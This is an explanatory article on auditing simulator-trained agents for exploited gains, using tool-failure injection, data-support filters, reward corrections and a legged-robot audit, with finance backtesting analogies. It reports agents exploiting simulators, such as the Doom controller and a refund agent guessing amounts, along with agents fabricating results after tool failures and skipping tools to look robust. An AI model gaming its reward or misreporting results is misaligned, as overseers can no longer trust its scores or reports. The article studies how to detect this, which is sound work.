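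In the invented company's simulator, calls to the order system never fail. Suppose the trained agent makes 20 calls per task and the reference policy 8. Suppose also that in deployment each call fails with probability f, independently of the others, and that any failed call ends the task. A task with n calls then gets through with probability (1 − f)^n, and the two policies do equally well when

0.84(1 − f)^20 = 0.60(1 − f)^8

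Dividing both sides gives (1 − f)^12 = 0.60/0.84, or about 0.714, so f is about 2.8%.

| Calls that fail | Trained policy | Reference policy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.0% | 60.0% | 24.0 |
| 0.5% | 76.0% | 57.6% | 18.3 |
| 1% | 68.7% | 55.4% | 13.3 |
| 2% | 56.1% | 51.1% | 5.0 |
| 2.8% | about 48% | about 48% | 0 |
| 5% | 30.1% | 39.8% | −9.7 |

If 1% of real calls fail and nothing else differs from the simulator, the company should expect a gain of about 13 points. The other 11 points of the simulated gain exist only because simulated calls always work. With 1,000 tasks per policy, sampling error in the two starting scores means the break-even failure rate could be anywhere from about 2.3% to 3.2%.

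The assumption that any failed call ends the task is a worst case, because agents retry. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) injected timeouts, rate limits and damaged responses into 20 office and shopping tasks, with an adjustable probability of a fault on each call. Agents with a simple loop of reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of the 47 faults they met (81%). Agents that also wrote reflections on their failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). The models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) suggests that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, can also recover from errors. In its tests on business software, API errors were about as common in the tasks the model completed as in those it failed.

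If an agent recovers from a fraction r of its failed calls, f in the formula becomes f(1 − r). If both policies recover from 81% of failures, the company's break-even rate rises from 2.8% to about 14%. But if the trained policy recovers from only 67% and the reference policy still recovers from 81%, the break-even rate is 6.6%. An auditor therefore has to measure recovery separately for each policy, which is a good reason to run the frozen policies rather than rely on the formula.

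The other doubtful assumption is that failures are independent. If the refund tool is down all afternoon, retrying is useless, and a policy that calls it ten times is no worse off than one that calls it once. The risk then depends on how many different tools a task requires. If the trained policy needs five tools and the reference policy four, and each tool is out of service with probability g, the policies break even when 0.84(1 − g)^5 = 0.60(1 − g)^4, or g is about 29%. The same two policies can therefore look fragile under brief random failures but quite robust under long outages.

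### Taking the friction from deployment records

An auditor who can add any cost, delay or failure, at any size, can make almost any policy fail, so the type and size of each addition should come from records. The company hasn't deployed either policy, but the software its support staff use already calls the same order system, so the records could come from those calls.

| Friction | Where to find its size | How to add it |
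|---|---|---|
| Failed calls | Error codes in the system's logs | Return the logged errors at the logged rate per call, including how long outages last |
| Slow calls | Logged response times | Advance a simulated clock, and let customers leave as real ones do |
| Rate limits | The provider's limits and logs of refused calls | Count the agent's own calls and refuse the excess |
| Customers who refuse, or return later | Past support chats | Have the customer decline, or come back the next day after the order has changed |
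| Sensor and motor noise, for a robot | Repeated measurements on the real machine | Add noise of the measured size to readings and commands |

Like market impact, the effect of a rate limit depends on the agent's behavior. If the order system accepts 400 calls a minute, it can support 50 tasks a minute with the reference policy, which makes 8 calls per task, but only 20 with the trained policy, which makes 20. A fixed failure rate per call would not capture this effect.

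*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) injected faults in the same proportions as failures reported in open-source tool projects. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard through which agents call tools. The reports came from 57,240 discussion threads across 1,774 projects, and a language model sorted them by type of failure. About 71% of the injected faults were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results that arrived without any warning, and 10% were delays and calls that never returned. On 25 tasks, with two open-weight models and three agent frameworks, the average task-completion score dropped from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one.

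That drop is much steeper than Gupta's recovery rates would suggest, partly because 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, and retrying can't fix those. People file bug reports about problems that persist, so the mix probably overstates the share of permanent faults, which is why Iannillo and colleagues treat it as a stress test. The mix also gives only the proportions of different faults, not how often calls fail. The company could use those proportions, but it would still need its own logs to know whether its failure rate is above or below 2.8%.

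Other tests fix the number of faults instead of the rate. One set of tests in *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent's first tool call fail, with an error such as a timeout, rate limit or server error, and scores what the agent does next. Accuracy across 21 models fell by roughly 30%. Every run gets exactly one failure, so these tests are a clean measure of recovery. But they can't produce a break-even rate, because a policy that makes more calls doesn't face more failures the way it would with a fixed fault rate.

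*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on that exposure. The team injected faults into 1,106 tasks, keeping each one solvable. Most of the twelve models did worse on tasks that needed five or more tools than on tasks that needed three or fewer. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, scored 57.7% on the shorter tasks and 46.2% on the longer ones, though GPT-5.4 hardly changed (44.2% and 42.2%). Longer tasks may also be harder for other reasons, which the comparison doesn't separate from the faults.

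#### Failures that leave no error message

Agents can react to an explicit error, but *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found that when agents failed, they usually did so silently, by confidently using a wrong tool result. The software records an agent's real tool responses, then reruns the agent with one response altered. It replays the recording as long as the agent makes the same calls and switches to the live tools once the agent does something different. This avoids part of the replayed-market problem, because the software stops using the recording at the point where it would no longer be accurate. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios, and the weakest passed 77.

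Sometimes an action succeeds but its confirmation is lost, so an agent that retries performs the action twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested an agent on tasks with this risk. When faults rose from a low to a high level, the agent's success rate fell from 92% to 64% on activating a customer's account, but only from 100% to 96% on an invoice task. The company should expect similar differences between its own task types, so a friction curve for refunds alone would be more informative than one for all 1,000 tasks. It should also check that its scoring rule counts a double refund as a failure.

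The scoring also can't rely on the agent's own account. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes make up a result after a tool fails, even when they are shown the error message. If the simulated customer decides whether the task succeeded and accepts what the agent reports, injecting failures could make the agent's real work much worse without changing its score.

### Noise as a guard against exploitation

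Developers can also add friction to the simulator during training to keep the agent from learning exploits. The best-known demonstration is the Doom agent that learned to stop simulated monsters from firing. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network on 10,000 episodes of random play to predict the next moment of the game, including whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the network's version of the game. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 in the real game counted as solving the task.

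The network predicts several possible next moments, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks among them. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
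| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | not reported | 210 ± 108 |

At low temperatures, the controller survived almost the whole simulated game but did no better than random play in the real one. At a temperature of 1.15, it scored lower in the simulation but more than five times as high in the real game.

At a temperature of 0.10 (the top row), the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the player does, according to Ha and Schmidhuber. Random play would presumably have scored about 2,100 there too. If so, the trained controller gained nothing over random play in either game, and D is close to zero despite a performance gap of almost 1,900 steps. By this explanation, the gap comes from an easy simulator rather than from exploitation. The exploit occurred in Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, where certain movements stopped the monsters from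 firing. More randomness makes such a trick unreliable, because the same movements no longer guarantee the same outcome.

Too much randomness also lowered scores in the real game. The simulated scores fall steadily as the temperature rises, so only testing in the real game could show that 1.15 was better than 1.00 or 1.30. The table gives a single result for each temperature, so part of the difference between neighbouring rows may be luck in training.

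Roboticists had encountered both problems in the 1990s. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in a simulator with one of three noise levels: none, the level they had measured on the real robot, or twice that level. They ran five evolutions at each level for each of two tasks, then tested the resulting controllers on the robot and scored from 0 to 10 how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

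| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Seeking a light | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

The scores are the researchers' own judgements and the samples are tiny, but the individual failures are instructive. In simulation without noise, one controller learned to circle the room by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot's turns were never that exact, so it drifted off the circuit and hit objects on its blind side. In simulation with double noise, a light-seeking controller came to depend on the noise. When the robot faced the lamp, the readings from its two light sensors were just too low to drive it forward, but random fluctuations regularly pushed them over the threshold. The real sensors were steadier, so the robot jittered on the spot.

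So a policy can learn to exploit added noise like any other feature of the simulator. Jakobi and colleagues hoped that extra noise would mask the simulator's errors, but found only inconclusive support for this. Their results favour noise of the measured size. For Ha and Schmidhuber, a temperature slightly above the normal 1.00 worked best. Domain randomisation, which randomises many features of the simulator at once, is a broader version of the same idea.

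### Re-scoring and retraining

These experiments trained a new policy at each noise level, whereas a break-even curve keeps the old policies and changes only the test. Re-scoring a frozen policy shows how much of its gain depends on the missing friction. This takes little compute, and the policy can't adapt to the auditor's particular version of the friction. Retraining shows whether a different policy could do well with the friction present.

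Financial strategies can improve considerably when their designers take costs into account. Novy-Marx and Velikov found that the most effective change was usually to require a stronger signal for buying a share than for keeping it, which reduces turnover. With such changes, most strategies that replace less than half their portfolio each month remained significantly profitable after costs, but few with higher turnover did. The improvement can also be too small to matter. *Accounting for the Anomaly Zoo* (2019) examined 120 strategies after their publication and found that average monthly returns after costs were −0.03% in their simple form and 0.04% to 0.13% in forms designed to limit costs. These returns are low partly because the strategies faded after publication, not only because of costs.

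Retraining helps language-model agents too. *Bench2Robust* (2026) used reinforcement learning on tasks with failing tools and gained 6.3 points on new retail tasks. Giving the untrained agent structured information about how to recover gained 16.8 points. Combining the two gained 20.7 points, with no measurable loss when the tools worked. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on typos, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions, but never on failed calls. The training still recovered about 27% of the accuracy lost to failed calls, perhaps because the model had learned to keep trying.

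Too much friction during training can keep an agent from learning well. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tools fail at random during training. Low failure rates did little harm, but at 10% the agent learned more slowly and ended up clearly worse. If the company retrains its agent under heavy friction and gets a poor result, the training may have failed even though a good policy exists.

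If retraining works, the company has a better agent but still doesn't know whether the old agent's score was real. The new agent also needs its own audit, because it may have learned the friction model's quirks. For example, if simulated failures always clear up on the third attempt, an agent could learn to make every call three times, much as the light-seeking robot learned to rely on noise.

### Fragile policies and untouched exploits

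A policy can fail a friction test without having exploited anything. If the company's agent has never encountered an error message, it may give up at the first one because it hasn't learned how to respond. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that this is common. On a sample of 200 tasks, their faults lowered five models' scores by 35 to 50 points compared with working tools. When a model failed, they gave it a brief explanation of what was wrong with the tools and let it try again, which recovered 25.5 to 35.5 points. Ten extra rounds without the explanation recovered only 3.5 to 11.5 points. An auditor can use the same kind of explanation as a control. If it restores most of the trained policy's gain, the policy failed mainly because it didn't recognise the faults, and its skill at the task may be genuine.

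Some injected faults give the agent no sign of error before it relies on them. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) altered tool results in τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. In one version, the airline's system reports that it has changed a booking when it hasn't. The study examined 44 runs in which the agent relied on a false result and evidence against it appeared at some point. In only 17 of them did the evidence appear before the agent first used the result. Trusting a false result with no sign of error lowers the score as much as ignoring evidence against it. Whether the difference matters depends on the purpose of the test, because both failures would hurt real customers but only ignoring evidence shows poor judgement.

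The opposite error is more dangerous, because an exploit that the chosen friction doesn't affect will pass. Iannillo and colleagues saw agents skip the tools and produce plausible answers without evidence. In 17 such runs the agent made no tool calls, so no fault could affect it. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task, but 1.2 for using its tools appropriately. Agents skipped the tools about as often without faults as with them, so they weren't responding to the friction, but skipping the tools did make them look more robust than they were. When Iannillo and colleagues left out every run in which no fault had fired, the drop in task completion grew from 60% to 67%.

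In the company's case, adding tool failures would penalise careful work more than guessing. Suppose a second trained agent also completes 84% of simulated tasks but makes only 4 calls, because it guesses refund amounts and the agreeable customer accepts them. At a failure rate of 2.8%, where the 20-call agent's advantage disappears, the guessing agent completes 75% of tasks and the reference policy 48%, so the guessing agent's gain rises from 24 points to 27. To detect the guessing, the company needs to add a friction that affects it, such as simulated customers who dispute wrong amounts as often as real customers did in past support chats.

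## Discounting reward earned where the simulator has little real data

Past support chats show how customers respond to what human agents have said. If the trained agent makes an offer that no human agent ever made, the chats contain no response to copy, so the simulated customer's reply is a guess. Some of these guesses will favour the agent too much, and training steers the agent towards the offers that produce them. Traders have a similar problem with shares that hardly anyone trades, where backtests often show large profits that nobody could collect. They use liquidity filters to remove trades that nobody could have made at the assumed size and price.

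### How traders filter a backtest

The simplest filter limits the influence of microcaps, companies small enough to rank in the bottom fifth of the New York Stock Exchange by market value. *Replicating Anomalies* (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2020) applied this filter when retesting 452 anomalies, which are patterns that supposedly predict which shares will do well. It weighted each share by the company's market value and used only New York Stock Exchange companies to decide which values of a characteristic counted as high or low. With these limits, 65% of the anomalies failed the usual test for ruling out luck, which requires an average return at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Among anomalies related to trading frictions, 96% failed.

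Microcaps make up 60% of US stocks by number but only 3% by value, according to the working version of the paper (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2017). A backtest that puts the same amount of money into every stock therefore puts most of it into a tiny part of the market, where trading is expensive.

The filter accounts for only part of the 65%. On the periods that the original studies used, Hou and colleagues found that 43.1% of anomalies failed without the limits on microcaps and 65.4% failed with them. The filter therefore added about 22 points, and roughly two-thirds of the failures would have happened without it.

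Chen and Zimmermann (2021), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, dispute what those other failures mean. They note that the 452 anomalies come from only 240 characteristics, and that the original papers gave clear evidence of profit for only 118 of these. They reproduced 117 of the 118 using methods close to the original ones, and the last narrowly missed. In their data, weighting by market value or removing the smallest companies lowered average returns by about 30%. So a filter can remove less than a third of the typical profit and still push many results below a pass mark. An auditor should report how much the gain shrinks as well as whether it passes. The problem may be worse in other markets. *Replicating and Digesting Anomalies in the Chinese A-share Market* limited microcaps in a similar way and found that 83.37% of 469 anomalies failed to replicate.

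Another filter caps each trade at a fraction of the volume actually traded. Zipline, an open-source backtesting program, by default fills at most 2.5% of the recorded volume in each time interval. With this cap, the backtest could fill at most 25,000 shares a day of the earlier order for 40,000 shares of a stock that trades 1 million a day. Some programs leave the cap off by default. QF-Lib's *SquareRootMarketImpactSlippage*, for example, checks volume only if the user sets a limit. With a limit of 0.5 and a daily volume of $1 million, the largest order is $500,000.

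Traders also estimate a strategy's capacity, which Novy-Marx and Velikov define as the amount of new money it can attract before it stops being profitable for the next trader. Every strategy has such a limit because of market impact. The trade in the earlier example broke even at about 12,700 shares, or roughly $630,000. Capacity estimates depend heavily on the assumed trading costs, so a range represents them better than a single figure.

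### Scoring data support

For an agent, the equivalent of a thinly traded share is a situation and action with few similar real records. The action matters as much as the situation, because the company's chats may contain thousands of refund requests but none where the agent offered three times the purchase price in store credit.

The company can score this data support by distance. It uses a language model to turn each point in its past chats, including what the agent did there, into a list of numbers, with similar points getting similar lists. For each point in a simulated conversation, it then finds the ten nearest real points and averages their distances. To choose a cut-off, it holds back some real chats and measures how far they lie from the rest.

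The cut-off should apply to whole conversations. If it allows 95% of individual real turns, and turns vary independently, only 36% of real 20-turn conversations would pass in full. It's better to record the most distant turn in each held-back conversation and choose a cut-off that 95% of those conversations meet.

The other way is to train several models of the customer on the same chats, each from a different random start, and see how much their predictions differ. The models should learn much the same thing where data are plentiful, but they tend to diverge where data are scarce because little constrains them. They can also agree and all be wrong. For example, if customers who gave up are missing from the chats, all the models may predict that customers stay. Agreement between several off-the-shelf language models is even weaker evidence of accuracy, since none of them was trained on the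 company's chats and all may be unrealistically polite.

Data support also shows only where the company can check its simulator, not whether the simulator is accurate there. A language model that plays a customer from written instructions may be wrong about the most common refund request, even if many real examples exist. The company should compare the simulator's replies with the recorded ones in the supported region before putting more trust in scores from there.

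Suppose the company has done this and sorts its 1,000 tasks into supported and unsupported. It sets the cut-off before looking at any scores. To compare both policies on the same tasks, it counts a task as unsupported if either policy's conversation goes beyond the cut-off.

| Tasks | Number | Completed by trained policy | Completed by reference policy | Extra successes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
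| Supported | 700 | 546 (78.0%) | 434 (62.0%) | 112 | 16.0 |
| Unsupported | 300 | 294 (98.0%) | 166 (55.3%) | 128 | 42.7 |
| All | 1,000 | 840 (84.0%) | 600 (60.0%) | 240 | 24.0 |

So 128 of the 240 extra successes, or 53%, come from 30% of the tasks. Luck can't easily explain this, because the two gains differ by 26.7 points and the standard error of that difference is about 3.8 points. The trained policy's 98% success rate on unsupported tasks is also suspicious, because the reference policy does a little worse on those tasks than on supported ones, as one might expect of unusual requests.

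The gain on supported tasks is 16 points. Across all 1,000 tasks, the gain would be 11.2 points if there were no gain on unsupported tasks, 16 if unsupported tasks improved as much as supported ones, and 24 if the simulator were right about everything. The gain could also be below 11.2, because the trained policy could do worse than the reference policy on unsupported tasks in deployment.

The company should also check how common such tasks are. If they make up 30% of the test set but only 5% of real conversations, then even if the simulator's scores are correct, the overall gain is 0.95 × 16 + 0.05 × 42.7, or about 17.3 points. The 24-point figure gives these tasks too much weight, just as a backtest that invests equally in every stock gives too much weight to microcaps.

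### Scarce resources and many copies

A volume cap can be applied to anything the agent can use up. Suppose a company's supervisors approve about 30 exceptional refunds a day, while the simulator approves every request. If the trained agent would request 200 a day at deployment scale, most of its simulated successes depend on the company approving more refunds than it ever has. The auditor can cap approvals at the recorded level, treat the remaining requests as refused, and score both policies again.

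Capacity here means the number of copies of the agent that can work at once. A simulator usually gives each conversation its own fresh database, so a thousand copies can each promise the same spare kettle to a different customer. To test for this, the auditor connects the copies to one shared database and plots the trained policy's gain over the reference policy as the number of copies increases.

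In the simulator, the trained agent completes 74% of exchanges and the reference policy 60%. Suppose 1,000 customers a day ask for an exchange, and the warehouse has enough spare stock for 650. The trained agent would complete 740 exchanges with unlimited stock but can complete only 650, while the reference policy still completes 600. The gain falls from 14 percentage points to 5. With stock for 500, both policies complete 500 and the gain disappears. The order system's limit on calls per minute, described earlier, is also a capacity limit, like the stock.

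Customers may also change their behaviour. If word spreads that the new agent approves refunds easily, more people will ask for one. A shared database won't reveal this, and past chats can't either, because the company has never run such an agent at that scale.

### Correcting the reward step by step

A filter gives each task a label, but an exploit may depend on just one step of a long conversation. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, correct the reward at every step. If an agent takes action a in state s and the next state is s′, they add

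Δr = log p_real(s′|s,a) − log p_sim(s′|s,a)

to the reward. The two probabilities are those of reaching s′ in deployment and in the simulator. The correction is zero when they are equal and negative when the simulator makes the outcome too likely.

Suppose a simulated customer accepts a type of proposal 90% of the time, while real customers accept it 30% of the time. With natural logarithms, the correction is log(0.3/0.9), or −1.10, when the simulated customer accepts, and log(0.7/0.1), or +1.95, when it refuses. Weighted by how often each happens in the simulator, the average correction is −0.79. The average correction is never positive for any pair of probabilities, and it is zero only when the simulator's probabilities match the real ones.

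Nobody knows these probabilities directly, so Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the correction with two classifiers, models trained to tell real records from simulated ones. The first sees the state, the action and the next state. The second sees only the state and the action. Write C₁ and C₂ for their estimates of the probability that a record is real. By Bayes' rule,

Δr = log[C₁/(1 − C₁)] − log[C₂/(1 − C₂)]

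Suppose that one in ten records of such a proposal is real. The second classifier, which is not given the customer's reply, puts the chance that a record is real at 10%. The first classifier is given the reply, and it lowers the chance to 3.6% because an acceptance is more typical of the simulator. The log-odds are −3.30 for the first classifier and −2.20 for the second, so the difference is again −1.10. Without the second classifier, the correction would also penalise proposals just because they are more common in simulated records. When Eysenbach and colleagues left that classifier out, their method did considerably worse.

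Eysenbach's (2020) blog post *Maintaining the illusion of reality* describes the aim as keeping the agent from taking actions that would reveal whether it is in the simulator. For instance, if a real wall is missing from the simulator, an agent that moves through the place where the wall should be reveals that it is in the simulator.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with simulated robots. In three of them, the robot practised with all its joints working, then had to perform with one disabled. In the fourth, the target setting had an obstacle that the practice setting lacked. On three of the four tasks, the method matched or beat training directly in the target setting, with 5 to 10 times less experience there. The target setting was also a simulation, so these results don't show how well the method works on a real robot.

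In one of their experiments, they trained a robot arm for 100,000 steps without the correction but kept measuring it. The correction became steadily more negative as the arm learned to rely on the joint that would be broken in the target setting. After they added the correction to the reward, its value rose back to around zero by about a million steps. An auditor can measure the correction without retraining anything and compare its average for the trained and reference policies. A much more negative average for the trained policy means that it relies more on events that are too common in the simulator. Measuring how much reward those events bring still takes a removal test.

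Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that the method finds a nearly optimal policy for the target setting if that setting's best policy would earn almost as much in the simulator. The proof assumes that everything possible in reality is also possible in the simulator. The method's main limitation is that the simulator must be random enough, but its designers can usually make it so by adding noise or combining several simulators. *MOBODY* (2025) reports that a later correction of this kind can fail when simulated and real outcomes barely overlap, and that the agent sometimes does worse than one trained in the ordinary way on recorded data. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, altering the simulated records themselves and keeping an alteration only where a second model supports it.

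A classifier could probably tell the invented company's real customers from simulated ones by their writing style alone, and would then penalise almost every simulated reply. The company could avoid this by recording only what the customer did, such as accepting, disputing or leaving. The classifiers also need real examples of the proposals in question. Eysenbach and colleagues collected them by regularly running the current policy in the target setting, but the company has only chats with human agents. Its estimate would therefore be little better than a guess in the unsupported region, where it most needs a correction.

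### Situations that look alike to the agent

Data support can also be misleadingly high when the agent can't see what makes a situation unusual. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. If the car can't distinguish an ambulance from a large white van, it keeps driving when it should pull over. A distance check would find plenty of support, because the ambulance looks to the car like thousands of ordinary vehicles.

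Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a simulated state a blind spot if the agent's action there is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to the agent. To find blind spots, they have a person either correct the agent while it works or demonstrate the task so that a program can compare the agent's choices with the person's. This feedback can give the same state conflicting labels, which a statistical procedure combines. A classifier then predicts which other states are likely to be blind spots. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can see, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

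A reviewer can prove a blind spot from a single unacceptable action but can't rule one out from many acceptable ones. Suppose that in 2% of refund requests the customer's account is under a fraud investigation, which only human staff can see. A reviewer who checks 50 requests that look the same to the agent has a 36% chance of finding none that involve such an account. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer must check about 149.

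The classifier's accuracy also depends on the kind of feedback it learns from. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) tested the method on modified versions of two simple games, with a computed policy as the human reviewer. In one game, the reviewer objected only to dangerous actions. The classifier was scored on states it had received no feedback about, using F1, a measure that accounts for both missed blind spots and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect result. It scored 0.70 after direct feedback on randomly chosen states, 0.52 after corrections, and 0.15 after demonstrations in which the reviewer also judged the actions where the agent would have differed. A good demonstrator avoids danger and so rarely shows the states in which the agent would go wrong.

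The company's past chats are demonstrations of this kind. Skilled staff don't propose absurd refunds, so the chats contain few angry replies to such proposals. The company would learn more by having staff review and correct the trained agent's own proposals. The classifier could then help in deployment too. In both games, an agent that asked for help when the classifier predicted a blind spot earned more reward than one that never asked, and it asked fairly rarely.

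### An audit of a learned robot simulator

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) reports the most detailed test of these ideas, for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Singh examined the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and commands. Its developers had released one trained model and ten recorded episodes of 20 seconds each. Singh rebuilt the model, trained new versions on the recordings, and trained walking policies inside these simulators. Singh then used a separate, hand-built physics model in place of the real robot. The developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in that physics model.

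A pilot study compared the released model with three rebuilt ones. The imagined return is the reward a policy earned in the simulator where it trained.

| Simulator used for training | Imagined return | Episodes with a fall in the physics model |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 2.07 | 10% |
| First rebuilt model | 5.13 | 100% |
| Second rebuilt model | 3.95 | 100% |
| Third rebuilt model | 3.79 | 100% |

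The policies with the highest imagined returns were the ones that always fell. These returns come from different simulators, so they don't measure exploitation by themselves. But elsewhere in the audit, less accurate simulators gave the developers' policy lower imagined returns, so simulator errors do not raise every policy's imagined return.

Singh traced the falls to missing data. The recordings contain 10,000 time steps of flawless trotting and no falls, so the rebuilt simulators had no examples of falls to learn from. At most 0.2% of the episodes simulated in them ended in a fall. Even when Singh gave these simulators the true history just before a real fall, they predicted the fall in no more than 12% of cases. The failed policies had also moved 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released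 model. Checking this distance would have picked out the three failures, but with only four policies the evidence is only suggestive.

#### Ranking errors without measuring them

A follow-up version of the released model makes five predictions at each step and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Singh found that at 100 steps ahead, or two seconds of walking, this disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, where 1 would mean that both gave the same order. Part of this correlation arises because both quantities grow as a prediction extends further ahead. When Singh held the episode and the number of steps fixed, the correlation was 0.42.

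Disagreement among the five predictors greatly underestimated the size of the error. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, whereas about 68% would have if the disagreement were accurate. It was too small by a factor of 6.6 at one step and 31 at 100 steps. One reason is that the predictors share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Five separately trained models did about twice as well but still greatly underestimated the error.

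The company can therefore use disagreement to decide which conversations to check first, but shouldn't treat it as a margin of error. A cut-off that works on the second turn may also be wrong on the twentieth. Rescaling the disagreement separately for each number of steps helped in Singh's tests, but large errors were still more common than expected from the rescaled figures.

Penalising disagreement between predictors during training didn't solve the problem either. When Singh rebuilt the model with five predictors and this penalty, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode. In a simulator trained on 6 million steps from the physics model, the policy learned to end its imagined episode almost immediately because the penalty outweighed any reward for walking.

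#### Failed alarms and misleading accuracy

Singh tested alarms meant to go off when a simulation became unreliable, but none worked. One checked whether the predicted joint angles changed as the predicted joint speeds implied. Given one bad step and one good one, its score was worse for the bad step 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. Another, based on how fast small errors were growing, got 50% on the same test, while counting the steps got 64%. Resetting the simulator to the true state whenever the first alarm went off left 10.1% more error than making the same number of resets on a fixed schedule.

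More accurate predictions did not produce better walking policies. One simulator trained on the 6 million steps predicted the physics model more accurately than the released model did at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. But when Singh ran the developers' policy in it, 39% of the imagined episodes ended in a fall, compared with none in the released model.

Singh then trained copies of the released model a little further on data from the physics model. All 18 copies tested became more accurate at 1 and 8 steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that mostly failed to walk. At the original learning rate, 20 training updates were enough to cause this. The three copies with the lowest error one step ahead all failed. The main statistical tests, which Singh had fixed in advance, were inconclusive about whether any of the accuracy checks predicts walking. The results do show that good accuracy on recorded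 motion is not enough to ensure that a model produces a policy that walks.

Singh got better results from a simpler check. He ran the developers' policy, which was known to walk, inside each simulator and measured how well it followed commands. Across the released model and its 18 copies, the ranking from this check had a correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking by how well each model's policy walked. Singh warns that the check may measure only how far each copy had moved from the released model. The check also requires a policy that already works. The company can use its reference policy, but would need to know how that policy performs with real customers to judge whether its performance in the simulator is realistic.

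The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground. The recordings came from a simulation, the physics model is Singh's own, and nothing ran on a physical robot. The policies had little training, and even the best in the main comparison of nine simulators fell in 31% to 45% of episodes. Singh also found design mistakes in the simulators trained from scratch, which may explain some of their failures. The exact figures probably won't carry over to other systems. But a policy that reaches situations the data doesn't cover, in a simulator whose training data contains no failures, is as much a risk for customer-service agents as for robots.

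### What filtering costs

Good behaviour also lacks support in the real data when it is new. Suppose some of the trained agent's 128 extra successes come from checking the courier's delivery photo, which human agents never had time to do, and others come from offering an absurd amount of store credit, which the simulated customer accepts. Both behaviours may be equally unlike anything in the company's records, in which case a filter removes both, although only the store credit exploits the simulator.

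*MOBODY* describes the same problem in training. Methods that favour situations where the simulator and reality agree can miss highly rewarding situations elsewhere, more often when the two differ a lot. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) tries to avoid this by treating unsupported actions selectively, using a learned model to predict where they lead. The method depends on a good model. The policies did worse with models taken from early in training, and on one dataset they could do worse than a version with no such model. The paper finds the predictions reliable enough for moderate departures from the data, but how to handle large ones remains open.

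Ignoring unsupported tasks does the most harm when a company uses the gain on supported tasks to choose between agents. Suppose that in deployment one agent gains 16 points on supported tasks and nothing on unsupported ones, while another gains 10 points on supported tasks and 40 on unsupported ones. If 30% of tasks are unsupported, their overall gains are 11.2 and 19 points, but a company that looked only at supported tasks would choose the first agent.

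## Correcting the score for the number of attempts

Suppose the company chose the agent it audited from 100 checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at different stages of training and under different settings. It scored each checkpoint on the same 400 simulated tasks and kept the best, which completed 88.5% of them. That checkpoint completed 84% of the 1,000 fresh tasks. Luck alone would produce a drop of about this size, so the drop need not mean that the agent had exploited some quirk of the first 400 tasks. Traders have formulas for how much luck to expect.

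### Why the best of many trials looks too good

Suppose two checkpoints both have a true success rate of 84%, but because the sample of tasks is limited, each is independently and equally likely to score 82% or 86%. Each checkpoint's score is right on average. But the company keeps whichever scores higher, and at least one scores 86% three times out of four. The winner's score therefore averages 85%, one point above its true success rate.

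*Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that the expected maximum of several unbiased estimates is at least as large as the largest true value. This follows from Jensen's inequality because the maximum is a convex function. The overstatement, known as the winner's curse, grows with the number of candidates and the noise in their scores.

### The Sharpe ratio and its deflated form

Traders usually rank strategies by the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2013) describes a strategy that buys shares that are cheap relative to company earnings and bets against expensive ones. It earned 0.43% a month with a standard deviation of 3.47%, so its monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.124. Multiplying this by √12 gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.43. Multiplying the monthly ratio by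 the square root of the number of months gives the t-ratio, the usual measure of whether an average differs from zero. This strategy's t-ratio is about 3, which would be convincing if it were the only strategy anyone had tried.

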